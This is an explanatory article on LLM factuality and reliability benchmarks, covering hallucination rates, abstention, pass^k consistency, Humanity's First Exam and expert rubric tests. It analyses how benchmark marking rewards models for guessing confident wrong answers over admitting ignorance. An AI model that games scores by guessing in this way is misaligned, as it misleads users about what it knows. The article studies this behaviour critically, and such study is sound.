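| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |

Haiku 4.5, a small model, answered fewer than half as many questions correctly as GPT-5 but scored better on the index because it declined most of the questions it couldn't answer.

Claude Fable 5 reached an index score of 40 in June 2026, seven points above the previous leader, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. The gain came mainly from higher accuracy, while Fable's hallucination rate was middling at 55%. Opus 4.8 again answered instead of Fable when a question triggered Fable's safeguards, which happened on 9% of the questions according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

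Two models did well in different ways in the November results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Gemini 4 Carbon gave fewer correct answers, but only about 5 wrong ones per 100 questions. More than 90% of the answers Carbon gave were correct, compared with about 75% for Fable 5.1.

OpenAI's newest models are closer to Fable 5.1 in this respect. Artificial Analysis reported on 17 November that GPT-6.2 Astra has a hallucination rate of 59% and the cheaper Sol 55%. Astra is second in accuracy to Claude Fable 5.2. The leading developers' models therefore differ much more in how often they guess than in how much they can recall.

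Version 1.1 appeared in October 2026 and has 3,000 questions, half as many as before. Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions and warns that most models score lower as a result. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 20. If the testers drop 30 of the questions it got right, its accuracy falls from 60% to 43% and its index from 40 to 14. Its hallucination rate stays at 50%, because correct answers are not part of that calculation. The fall in Google's hallucination rate from 88% to 11% is therefore unlikely to be a side effect of dropping easy questions.

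But the removal of easy questions cannot be the only difference between the versions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* gave Fable 5.1 an index of 43 and an accuracy of 67% in September, and both figures are slightly higher on version 1.1. Results also changed within version 1.0. Fable 5's index rose from 40 in June to 43 in August, when *AA-Omniscience* listed its accuracy as 65%. The August figures imply a hallucination rate of about 63%, although the number of wrong answers per 100 had hardly changed. This could happen if the marker began accepting near misses it had previously called partly right. Small differences between models are meaningful only if the results come from the same version and date.

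Contamination is less of a concern here than with Humanity's Last Exam, because Artificial Analysis published only a tenth of the original questions. When it compared 86 models on the public and private questions in October, the average difference in index was 0.2 points, with slightly lower scores on the public ones.

No model led in every domain at launch. Claude Opus 4.1 came first in law, software engineering and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast was sixteenth overall but seventh in science. Artificial Analysis now presents domain results as a colour chart that scales each domain separately. The chart shows which model is strongest in law, for example, but not what share of the legal questions that model gets right, which matters a good deal for judging breadth.

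### Why larger models know more but may still guess

Among models whose weights anyone can download, accuracy clearly rises with the number of weights, probably because isolated facts can't be compressed. A model can apply one grammar rule to a million sentences, but it has to store each painter's birthday separately. Artificial Analysis takes the high accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro and Fable 5 as a hint that both are very large.

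The hallucination rate does not change steadily with model size. It depends on what a model does when it doesn't know a fact, and later training can make it more or less likely to guess. Gemini 3 Pro got at least 14 more questions right per 100 than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was just as likely to guess on the rest. It still gave fewer wrong answers, about 41 per 100 questions instead of 55, because it had fewer questions left to guess at.

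Abstaining can even be easier for a model that knows little. If it has read nothing about Estonian tax law, it can decline every question about it. A model that has read a little must judge each question separately, and may mistake half-remembered facts for real ones. In September, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on the test, at 1%. Its name suggests that it has about a billion weights, which is tiny by current standards, but a model can achieve such a rate by declining nearly every question.

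A model can also improve overall while its hallucination rate rises. Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 percentage points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. If those 7 points are on the index, Opus 5 must have gained more right answers than wrong ones.

### SimpleQA Verified

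OpenAI's SimpleQA is a second test of recall. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced its 4,326 short questions, which cover subjects from science to television. GPT-4o and Claude scored below 50% at the time.

The set had some strange features. No fewer than 119 of its questions asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut it to 1,000 questions by removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and checking the answers against several sources. They also widened the acceptable range for many numerical answers. When testing models without tools, they got these results, in per cent:

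| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | F1 score | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 55.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 52.3 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 62.6 | 3.0 | 34.9 | −28.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 28.3 | 2.9 |

Haas and colleagues rank models by F1 score, the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. The last column applies AA-Omniscience's marking, which deducts a point for each wrong answer, to the same replies. Claude Opus 4 is behind GPT-4o on F1 but 31 points ahead under this marking.

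The F1 score penalises guessing only lightly. If a model's score is a fraction *F*, answering one more question raises the score on average whenever the chance of being right is above *F*/2. Gemini 2.5 Pro could therefore improve its F1 score by answering any question on which it was more than 28% confident, and it attempted nearly every question.

Haas and colleagues work at Google, whose Gemini 2.5 Pro came first. They also favoured questions that GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and an older Gemini model had all got wrong, which may have lowered the scores of later models from the same families. Gemini 2.5 Pro also led on the original SimpleQA, so this selection doesn't explain its lead.

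On both tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best models of 2025 at recalling facts and among the worst at declining to answer. Neither test distinguishes facts that are absent from a model's weights from facts that are merely hard to retrieve. Google's FACTS Parametric reduces this ambiguity by using only questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, which models have very probably seen in training, according to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025). Its questions also reflect what many users want to know, so few are likely to concern obscure topics such as Colombian municipalities.

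### Why training leaves false statements

The most developed explanation of this guessing comes from Kalai and colleagues, whose lower bound on false statements appeared earlier. The bound links generating valid statements to recognising them.

Any model can be used as a sorter that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. The test mixture is half valid statements, drawn as they occur in the training data, and half random errors. If the sorter rejects a share *r* of the valid statements and accepts a share *s* of the errors, its sorting error is (*r* + *s*)/2.

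Each error that the sorter accepts has a probability above 1/|*E*|. If the sorter accepts a share *s* of all the errors, the model must generate those errors at least *s* of the time.

Rejecting valid statements also has a cost. A well-calibrated model puts about as much probability below the cutoff as the training data does, which is *r*. Valid statements can take up only a little of this, at most |*V*|/|*E*|, because there are |*V*| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest must fall on errors. Adding the two amounts, and allowing *δ* for imperfect calibration, gives

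$$\text{err} \geq r + s - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta = 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

A calibrated model that can't recognise valid statements of some kind will also generate false ones. Models rarely make spelling mistakes, which are easy to recognise, but they often get obscure birthdays wrong because a wrong date is hard to tell from the right one.

How common such facts are can be estimated with a method of Alan Turing's. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net. Then the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once indicates how often the model will face a question on which it has seen nothing. If *sr* is that share among *N* examples, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability,

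$$\text{err} \geq sr - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where |*E<sub>c</sub>*| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*. For birthdays, with *sr* at 20% and perfect calibration, the guaranteed error rate is about 19% if *N* is a billion but only about 8% if *N* is a million. The often repeated rule that errors at least equal the share of facts seen once is thus an approximation for very large collections of text.

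Other errors do not involve rare facts. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", although the question contained all the information it needed. R1, a related reasoning model, reliably found the one D by spelling out the word before answering.

One objection is to the theory's definition of truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework, a fact is whatever the source of the training documents could contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version partly avoids this problem by starting from a set of valid statements, but it assumes that the training data contain no errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors in real data would only make hallucination worse. The larger limitation is that the bound covers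 base models, so it doesn't explain why a finished product still invents birthdays after months of further training.

### When a guess is worth making

Their answer to that is the way developers mark models. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *λ* points and an abstention earns 0. A model that is right with probability *p* can expect

$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

from answering. This is above zero only if

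$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

Ordinary marking does not penalise wrong answers (*λ* = 0), so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than not answering. AA-Omniscience deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one (*λ* = 1), so a model should answer only if it is more than 50% confident. Answering at 40% confidence would lose it 0.2 points on average.

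Kalai and colleagues propose that if a user wants answers only above a confidence *t*, a wrong answer should lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. For 75% it is 3, although their paper lists 2, apparently by mistake. They want well-known benchmarks to adopt such penalties and state the threshold in each question's instructions. A tester could then see whether a model becomes more cautious as the threshold rises.

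AA-Omniscience penalises wrong answers, but its instruction to the model states only that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, not how much better. A model that answers at 40% confidence may be poorly calibrated, or it may be reasonably well calibrated but give the warning little weight. The hallucination rate can't distinguish between these explanations. The confidence levels that models state on Humanity's Last Exam are more direct evidence of calibration.

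Artificial Analysis' overall intelligence index also weakens the penalty. It gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the complement of the hallucination rate 5%, rather than using the AA-Omniscience index. A model can therefore score slightly lower after learning a new fact. Take a model like Fable 5.1, with 68 right, 22 wrong and 10 others per 100. If it turned one abstention into a right answer, the extra accuracy would add 0.10 points, but the hallucination rate would rise from 22/32 to 22/31, which would subtract 0.11.

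*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) restates the argument about incentives in *Nature*, a peer-reviewed journal. The argument is plausible because companies advertise their benchmark scores. It also fits the finding that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. But incentives can't fully explain how often models guess. Anthropic and Google faced the same benchmarks in 2025, yet Claude Opus 4 declined 64.5% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified while Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 1.1%, so developers evidently had some choice. Google's hallucination rate was much lower a year later, perhaps because the company responded to tests like AA-Omniscience or wanted a more cautious product for other reasons.

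### Abstaining and looking things up

None of this makes false answers inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer the questions those cover and decline all others. It would never hallucinate, but it would be nearly useless as a general assistant.

Real models show a milder form of the same trade-off. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate in November, 4%, but was not among the top three on the index, so it scored at most 46. By the formula, that means it got fewer than half of the questions right. Carbon, Google's next model, guesses slightly more often and gets at least 10 more questions right per 100.

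Per 100 questions, Carbon gives about 9 fewer right answers than Fable 5.1 and 17 fewer wrong ones. Carbon is therefore the better source if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good, which is surely true for drug doses. Someone who wants a name to look up, and will recognise a wrong one, may be better off with Fable 5.1.

Retrieval offers a way out of this trade-off, because a model can look up facts it doesn't know. Haas and colleagues report that models score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified once they can use tools. The questions are hard to answer from memory, but the answers are on the web. Low closed-book accuracy is therefore a much smaller handicap for an assistant with a search engine, though searching introduces its own errors.

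Kalai and colleagues warn that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing reliable, ordinary marking still rewards inventing an answer over leaving it blank, and for some questions no source has the answer. A model must also search when it needs to, and choosing the right search terms takes some background knowledge. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about "MCP", which in AI usually means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model without that knowledge may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead.

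## Easy questions asked repeatedly and in altered form

Language models produce text partly at random, so a model may answer a question correctly one time and wrongly the next. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) illustrates this with a chatbot that is asked the same simple sum a hundred times and gets it right most of the time, but not always.

One correct answer is therefore weak evidence about the next. A model that answers a question correctly only half the time has an even chance of passing a single trial, but a one in sixteen chance of passing four in a row. Showing that a model is reliable takes many more trials. To rule out an error rate of 1% or more on a question with 95% confidence, a tester needs 299 correct answers in a row, since 0.99<sup>299</sup> is just under 5%. An error rate of 1% hardly matters to someone asking about recipes, but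 a company that uses a model to sort 10,000 customer messages a day would misdirect about a hundred of them.

### Two ways to count repeated attempts

Researchers summarise repeated attempts with two measures that have confusingly similar names. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p* and its attempts are independent, then

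$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

If each attempt has a 90% chance of being right, four independent attempts have a 99.99% chance of including at least one right answer (pass@4) and a 66% chance of all being right (pass^4). Pass@*k* suits work in which a wrong attempt does little harm and somebody can recognise a right one, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. A person who asks once and acts on the reply gets no benefit from better answers the model might have given on other attempts.

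Testers don't know *p* and have to estimate it from a limited number of runs. If a model is right in *c* of *n* runs, the usual estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The second fraction is the share of all possible sets of *k* runs that contain no mistake. Suppose a model answers a prompt six times and gets it right five times. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs, and only 5 of them leave out the wrong one, so the estimate of pass^4 is one third. The estimate of pass@4 is 100%, because any four runs include at least three correct ones. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48% for pass^4, but that method overestimates the true value on average.

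Suppose this prompt is one of four versions of a task, and the model always gets the other three right. It has then given 23 correct answers out of 24, or 96%, but its chance of completing four runs of the whole set without a mistake is still only one third.

### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind built a benchmark around this difference and released it on 24 November 2026 on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 elementary prompts, some with images, that cover 20 basic skills. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. Models answer each prompt in a single turn, without outside tools.

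The project began with posts on X and Reddit showing new models failing at easy tasks. Kelly and colleagues sorted these failures into five areas: logical reasoning, visual perception, basic arithmetic and counting, obeying constraints, and questions with false premises. After a trial with 500 prompts, they divided the areas into 23 narrower skills and wrote new questions for each skill. One skill is manipulating symbols strictly by rule while ignoring what they mean. Another is following an instruction that goes against what the model would naturally write, such as a ban on a common word.

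Each original question had to be simple to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and have "shock value", meaning that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. At least one of five models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5) also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. The team found 321 questions that met every condition, and fewer than half of them became families in the finished exam.

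The main measure, family pass^4, requires a model to succeed on every version of a task in every one of four runs, which means sixteen correct answers. Family pass@4 is the lenient counterpart and requires only a success within four attempts. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between them the Family Reliability Gap. They tested 18 models, and the five best had these results, shown here beside the example of 23 correct answers out of 24:

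| Measure | Example | Five best models |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers correct (pass@1) | 96% | 96–98% |
| Family pass@4 | 100% | 100% |
| Family pass^4 | 33% | 80.5–92.4% |

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, and the five best models averaged 85.8%. Lighter and cheaper models did far worse on the strict measure. Among twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the lowest score on that measure, family pass^4, was 18.6%, although all twelve scored at least 98.5% on the lenient measure, family pass@4.

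The strict scores also indicate that mistakes are concentrated in a minority of families. If a model were right 97% of the time and its mistakes fell at random, it would get sixteen answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The leading models did much better than that, so they must be close to reliable on most of these easy tasks and fail repeatedly on a few.

Asking three times and taking the majority answer works well for a prompt that the model gets right five times in six, since it raises accuracy from 83% to about 93%. But for a prompt that the model gets right only one time in three, it lowers accuracy from 33% to about 26%, and a user rarely knows which kind of prompt they have.

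Kelly and colleagues treat family pass@4 as the ceiling of a model's ability, which would mean the best models can do all of these tasks but don't always succeed. This overestimates ability on questions with few plausible answers. Someone who can't count coffee mugs but guesses among five possible numbers will be right at least once in four attempts 59% of the time. The single-answer scores of 96–98% are better evidence that the leading models have the skills.

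### Whether the exam is fair

Selecting questions that models had failed makes the results look worse than everyday use would. The filter was much milder than the one for Humanity's Last Exam, since it kept a question if a panel of five models, with four attempts each, gave even one wrong answer. A question that every model had a 97% chance of answering correctly on each attempt would still have a 46% chance of being kept. At 99.5%, the chance would be about 10%. But the filter excluded questions that the panel never missed, which presumably include most of what people ask on an ordinary day. A family pass^4 of 92.4% therefore doesn't mean that Astra is unreliable on 7.6% of all easy questions.

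The demand for shock value also distorts the sample. A miscounted row of mugs makes a better social media post than a wrong date in a meeting summary, even though the wrong date probably does more harm.

Google also sells some of the models that it ranks. LSDI's *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) cautions that the exam is a benchmark promoted by Google DeepMind, not an independent evaluation. The results don't look like self-promotion, since a competitor came first. The choice of screening models may even have put Google at a slight disadvantage. Two of the five were Google's, two were Anthropic's and one was OpenAI's, so if models from the same company tend to share weaknesses, the exam contains more questions that suit OpenAI's models. Outsiders can't test this properly because Google has published only about a fifth of the prompts, though keeping the rest private protects them from contamination.

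Chance also affects the scores, because there are only 136 families. If each family counts as either passed or failed, the margin of error is about four points either way for the top score and more for the lower ones. Differences of a point or two between models ranked next to each other therefore mean little.

The scores don't show that people are more reliable than these models on such tasks, even if people find each one easy. Kelly and colleagues describe the tasks as ones that a majority of people can complete, which is a modest standard, and someone who completes a task once might not complete four versions of it on four occasions. A person who answers each prompt correctly 99% of the time, with errors occurring at random, would get all sixteen right in 85% of families, which is about the average score of the five best models.

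Measuring human consistency fairly would be awkward, because a person who sees the same neon sign four times remembers the answer. Testers would have to leave weeks between attempts or give each version to different people. They would also have to decide how hard volunteers should try, since bored volunteers miscount and careful ones who check each answer may get nearly everything right. The careful volunteer is the better comparison for the ideal of a system that answers as well as a panel of experts, and 92.4% still falls short of that standard.

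The exam may not stay difficult for long. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress by leading models over the previous six months and invites the public to submit everyday questions that models still get wrong. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the competition runs until 15 December and offers $50,000 in prizes. If Google adds the winning questions, scores will probably fall without any model getting worse, as they did when Artificial Analysis removed the easy questions from AA-Omniscience.

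### Mistakes in reading images

Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues recorded. One published prompt shows coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them (four). Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order (green, yellow, white, blue and blue). Models from several companies fail both.

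For the neon sign, a model has to read the words, find the third letter in each, identify its colour and list the colours in order. Every step except identifying the colours would be trivial if the words were typed out. More reasoning effort helped much less on visual tasks than on text and symbols, probably because a model can only reason in text about what it has already extracted from the picture. When DeepSeek's R1 counted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" by spelling out the word, it could write down every letter it needed. But a model that has mistaken a yellow letter for a white one can still list the wrong colour after pages of reasoning.

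Humanity's Sixth Sense, a separate test with similar results, asks about things that people pick up at a glance, such as whether a car can fit through the gap between parked ones or who in a room has unspoken authority. Scale Labs and the start-up Elorian created the test, which has 288 tasks with still scenes and 234 with video clips. According to the Russian-language article *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), people scored 93.1%, and the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 46.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%.

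Scale Labs examined more than 8,500 wrong answers and attributed 94% of them to missed visual cues and 5% to faulty logic. Letting the models reason longer, for about 4,000 tokens per answer on average, did not help and sometimes lowered accuracy. Cropping the pictures to imitate a closer look made very little difference.

The article's claim that the best model is only slightly better than chance is hard to believe, because the median model scored 30.9%. If chance were close to 50%, most models would have done much worse than random guessing. Sorting errors into vision and logic also takes judgement, since someone who misjudges who is in charge of a meeting may have seen every face clearly and drawn the wrong conclusion. The gap of nearly 40 points between people and the best model is too large for either problem to explain. But these tasks involve intentions and social cues as well as sight,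 so they are less basic than counting mugs. GPT-6 Astra is also older than GPT-6.2 Astra, which leads Humanity's First Exam.

### Reordered options, negations and false premises

Random variation would disappear if the software always picked the most probable next piece of text, but rewording a question could still change the model's answer. Humanity's First Exam therefore includes variants as well as repeats in its families of questions.

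Artificial Analysis tests this more directly with AA-Symmetry, which reorders or rewords a question's options, or negates the question, and checks whether the model's choice stays consistent. The test is part of an index for "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of options and give a probability for each. Testers can therefore see small shifts in confidence as well as changed answers.

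A question scores 0 if the model's preferred option changes between its forms. Otherwise the score is

$$1 - \left(\max_f \frac{p_f - 1/K}{1-1/K} - \min_f \frac{p_f - 1/K}{1-1/K}\right),$$

where *K* is the number of options and *p<sub>f</sub>* is the probability of the preferred option in form *f*. The fractions rescale each probability so that 0 means chance and 1 means certainty. Artificial Analysis reports the result on a scale from 0 to 100.

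Suppose a customer writes that a payment has been failing for three days and the rent is due tomorrow. Asked whether the message is urgent, the model gives "yes" a probability of 90%. When the options swap places, "yes" falls to 80%. When the question becomes "Can this message wait?", the matching answer is "no", and the model gives it 70%. With two options, these probabilities rescale to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so the score is 1 − 0.4, or 60 out of 100. If the model had answered that the message could wait, it would have contradicted itself and so scored 0.

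The score measures how consistent a model's answers are, whether or not they are correct. A model that classed the message as "not urgent" in every form, with the same probability each time, would score 100. So would a model that always gave its preferred option a probability of 51%, even though that is only a slight preference. Artificial Analysis sensibly combines AA-Symmetry, which has a 15% weight in the index, with tests that measure correctness.

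To respond correctly to a question with a false premise, a model has to reject the premise. For example, no year correctly answers "In which year did Norway leave the European Union?", because Norway never joined. A model that gives a year has hallucinated, even if it would answer correctly when asked directly whether Norway had ever been a member. Training may encourage this mistake, because most questions in the training data have sound premises and most good replies simply answer them.

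Trick questions can exploit a model's memory in a similar way. A familiar riddle is whether a kilogram of feathers weighs less than a kilogram of lead. If a tester changes it to two kilograms of feathers, a model may recognise the riddle and reply that the feathers and lead weigh the same. A test that uses only the familiar version can easily miss this mistake, since the memorised answer is correct there. Catching such mistakes is one advantage of writing three variants of every question.

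A model trained heavily on trick questions may also start to dispute sound premises, and a test made up entirely of trick questions would reward it for disputing every premise. A fair test therefore needs ordinary questions too, just as a fair test of abstention needs questions that the model can answer.

### Questions with many acceptable answers

Variation is not always a fault. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Visibility Rankings Aren't Stable*, the market-research company SparkToro found that AI tools gave a different list of recommended brands more than 99% of the time when someone repeated the same question. Two different lists of running shoes can both be good, and a knowledgeable shop assistant might also name different shoes on different days. But a user who sees only one list may wrongly assume that the model would consistently rank the same brand first.

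Repeating a question can show whether the varying answers follow a stable pattern. The marketing-software company IQRush tracked which websites AI search tools cited and measured how many answers it took for the ranking of the most cited sites to stabilize. Across 30 combinations of tool and topic, it usually took 33 to 94 answers, and three rankings were still unstable after 125. IQRush has an interest in the result because it sells software that measures citations in the way its paper recommends, but Search Engine Journal notes that a separate team reported something similar in April.

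For long answers, exact repetition is too much to ask and researchers need another standard. Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, had 47 people rate the replies of ten models to 62 questions. The raters compared each reply with one reference answer that experts had approved, on a scale from 1 (completely unfaithful) to 5. Despite its name, "response drift" here means distance from the reference and not change over time:

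$$\text{deviation} = \frac{5-\text{rating}}{4}.$$

Claude had an average deviation of 47% and Gemini 49%, while the other eight models, including ChatGPT, fell between 78% and 81%. These figures are more likely to reflect differences in content and emphasis than errors, because ChatGPT's deviation was about 80% even in mathematics, where leading models do very well on other tests. Aledhari and colleagues warn that a reply can differ from the reference and still be valid. They also used each company's ordinary web interface, so the results depend on its settings as well as on the model.

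The study also measured how consistent each model's replies were, which is more useful here. Consistency ranged from 0.72 for Mistral to 0.85 for Claude and Gemini. DeepSeek scored 0.83, close to the top, yet its deviation from the reference answers was among the highest, at 80.5%. Someone who asked DeepSeek the same question several times would have received similar replies, but would have learned little about whether an expert would agree with them.

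## Professional questions marked by experts

Legal memos and treatment plans can't be marked with an answer key, because two competent lawyers may write quite different memos on the same case. Testers instead ask experts to write a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. Human markers or a language model then compare each answer with the rubric and award points. Many tests also set a score above which a question counts as solved.

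### How a rubric turns an answer into a score

Suppose a 70-year-old man who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks what he can do about a sore back. A doctor writes five criteria and gives each a weight from 1 to 10. A model replies with a friendly, well-organised page that meets all but one of them:

| Criterion | Weight | Met |
|---|---|---|
| Warns against ibuprofen and similar painkillers, which can cause serious bleeding with warfarin | 10 | No |
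| Lists symptoms that need urgent care, such as numbness in both legs | 3 | Yes |
| Advises him to keep moving gently | 2 | Yes |
| Suggests a heat pack | 1 | Yes |
| Uses plain language | 1 | Yes |

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Xpertbench*, use weights of this kind to score professional work. If *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of criterion *i*, and *x<sub>i</sub>* is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

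$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The reply earns 7 points out of 17, or 41%, because one omission lost it the other 10. It would score 80% if the criteria had equal weight, and it would fail if an answer had to meet every criterion. The same answer can therefore get very different scores on two tests without either marker making a mistake.

### Executive decisions

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 413 decisions of the kind European managers face. Forty-seven people with business experience wrote the questions from cases they had worked on in finance, marketing, general business and product management. Each question is about 200 words long and has a checklist of 5 to 10 points. The models had no tools or files.

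Two experts marked each answer without knowing which model had written it. They recorded each checklist point as met, partly met or missed, scored the answer from 1 to 5 on each of five general qualities (such as reasoning and knowledge of local rules), and ranked all the answers to the question. Marking the six answers to one question took an expert about five hours, so the project took more than 4,000 hours. An answer counted as solving the question if its scores for the general qualities averaged at least 3 and it met at least 60% of the checklist, with half credit for points partly met.

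For 33 of the questions, the experts who wrote them also wrote ideal answers, which other experts marked blind alongside the models' answers.

| Respondent | Solved, all 413 | Solved, the 33 | Checklist met, the 33 | General quality, the 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question authors | – | 92.4% | 94.9% | 4.33 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.9% | 39.4% | 54.8% | 4.04 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 33.3% | 51.0% | 3.80 |
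| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 21.2% | 46.6% | 3.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 24.2% | 45.3% | 3.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 12.1% | 37.8% | 3.16 |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 13.6% | 36.9% | 3.05 |

On the questions the humans answered, they scored 92.4% and Fable 5 scored 39.4%, a gap of 53 points. Fable 5's 56.9% is for the full set, so it isn't comparable with the human score. But the humans had a large advantage because they had written both the questions and the checklists, and would be expected to meet nearly all of their own points. On general quality, which doesn't depend on the checklist, they led Fable 5 by only 0.29 on a five-point scale.

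The blind rankings are stronger evidence that the experts' answers were better. Markers ranked the human answer first 74% of the time and Fable 5's 9%, although the checklist they had just filled in may have influenced them. A fairer test would give each question to a specialist who had not seen it before.

One published example shows how a fluent answer can fail. The head of a German grocery chain with €12 billion in revenue wanted 20% growth and a higher profit margin within five years. He asked for a one-page memo recommending one of three plans, two of which involved a large expansion into Italy. The model recommended investing mainly in the German stores, with a small Italian trial. One marker gave the memo an average of 4.2 for general quality but only 2 of the 8 checklist points. The other gave it 1.8 for general quality and 1.5 checklist points.

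The memo did not fully explain how the chain would raise the €2.4 billion in extra revenue it needed. It accounted for at most €1.9 billion and attributed the rest to new shops and the trial, without giving figures. Both markers scored its reasoning low. But the checklist also included a year-by-year breakdown of investment and a comparison of labour costs with and without entering Italy, which the question had not requested and a chief executive who asked for one page might not have missed.

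The way the questions were written also lowered the models' scores. Authors rewrote each question or its checklist, about 30 times on average, until an automatic marker found that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, met no more than 60% of the points, which is also the share needed to pass. As with Humanity's Last Exam, this favoured questions that models get wrong, though the screening model was much weaker than the best models tested.

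Arnal and colleagues work for Sovrano AI, which recruited and paid the experts. Their conclusion that human marking has no substitute suits the company, which has its own panel of markers. The stipends were based on early-career salaries, so many of the experts may not have been senior executives. Fable 5 dates from June 2026, and the results don't cover Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Carbon.

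### Differences between professions

XpertBench covers more fields. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, gathered 1,346 tasks from finance, law, education, healthcare, computer science, engineering and the humanities. The typical rubric has about 17 criteria. Liu and colleagues tested models on 245 of the tasks and reported five fields separately, in per cent:

| Model | Overall | Finance | Law | Education | Engineering and applied science | Humanities and social science |
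|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.2 | 73.3 | 65.5 | 58.0 | 49.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8 | 84.7 | 64.8 | 59.3 | 42.8 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.1 | 62.4 | 53.9 | 52.4 | 37.3 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.2 | 30.3 | 47.3 | 47.9 | 25.5 | 52.3 |

These percentages are average shares of the available points, so Claude's 83% in the humanities doesn't mean that it solved 83% of the tasks, and the score isn't directly comparable with the solve rates in EuroExec. If the sample kept the proportions of the full set, it included only about 21 tasks from the humanities and social sciences, too few to separate Claude from GPT-5.4 there.

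GPT-5.4 leads Claude by 11 points in finance and trails it by 7 in engineering. The best score has risen above Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 54 points in finance, but by only 18 in law and 11 in education.

Even within finance, scores vary widely between tasks that a client would expect an experienced analyst to do. In an older finance test run by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, the best score was 84.8% for analysing company earnings and 34.5% for building financial models, which means forecasting a company's accounts in a spreadsheet. Models scored highest when they had to find and summarise information, and lower when they had to reconcile figures from several documents.

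The leading models in XpertBench could search the web, but Liu and colleagues found that prolonged browsing sometimes filled an answer with irrelevant material. They also found that an early conceptual mistake could ruin the rest of the answer. Their "expert gap" is the distance between the models' scores and full marks. They did not compare the models with practising professionals, and a good lawyer might also miss several of the 17 or so points that another lawyer had listed.

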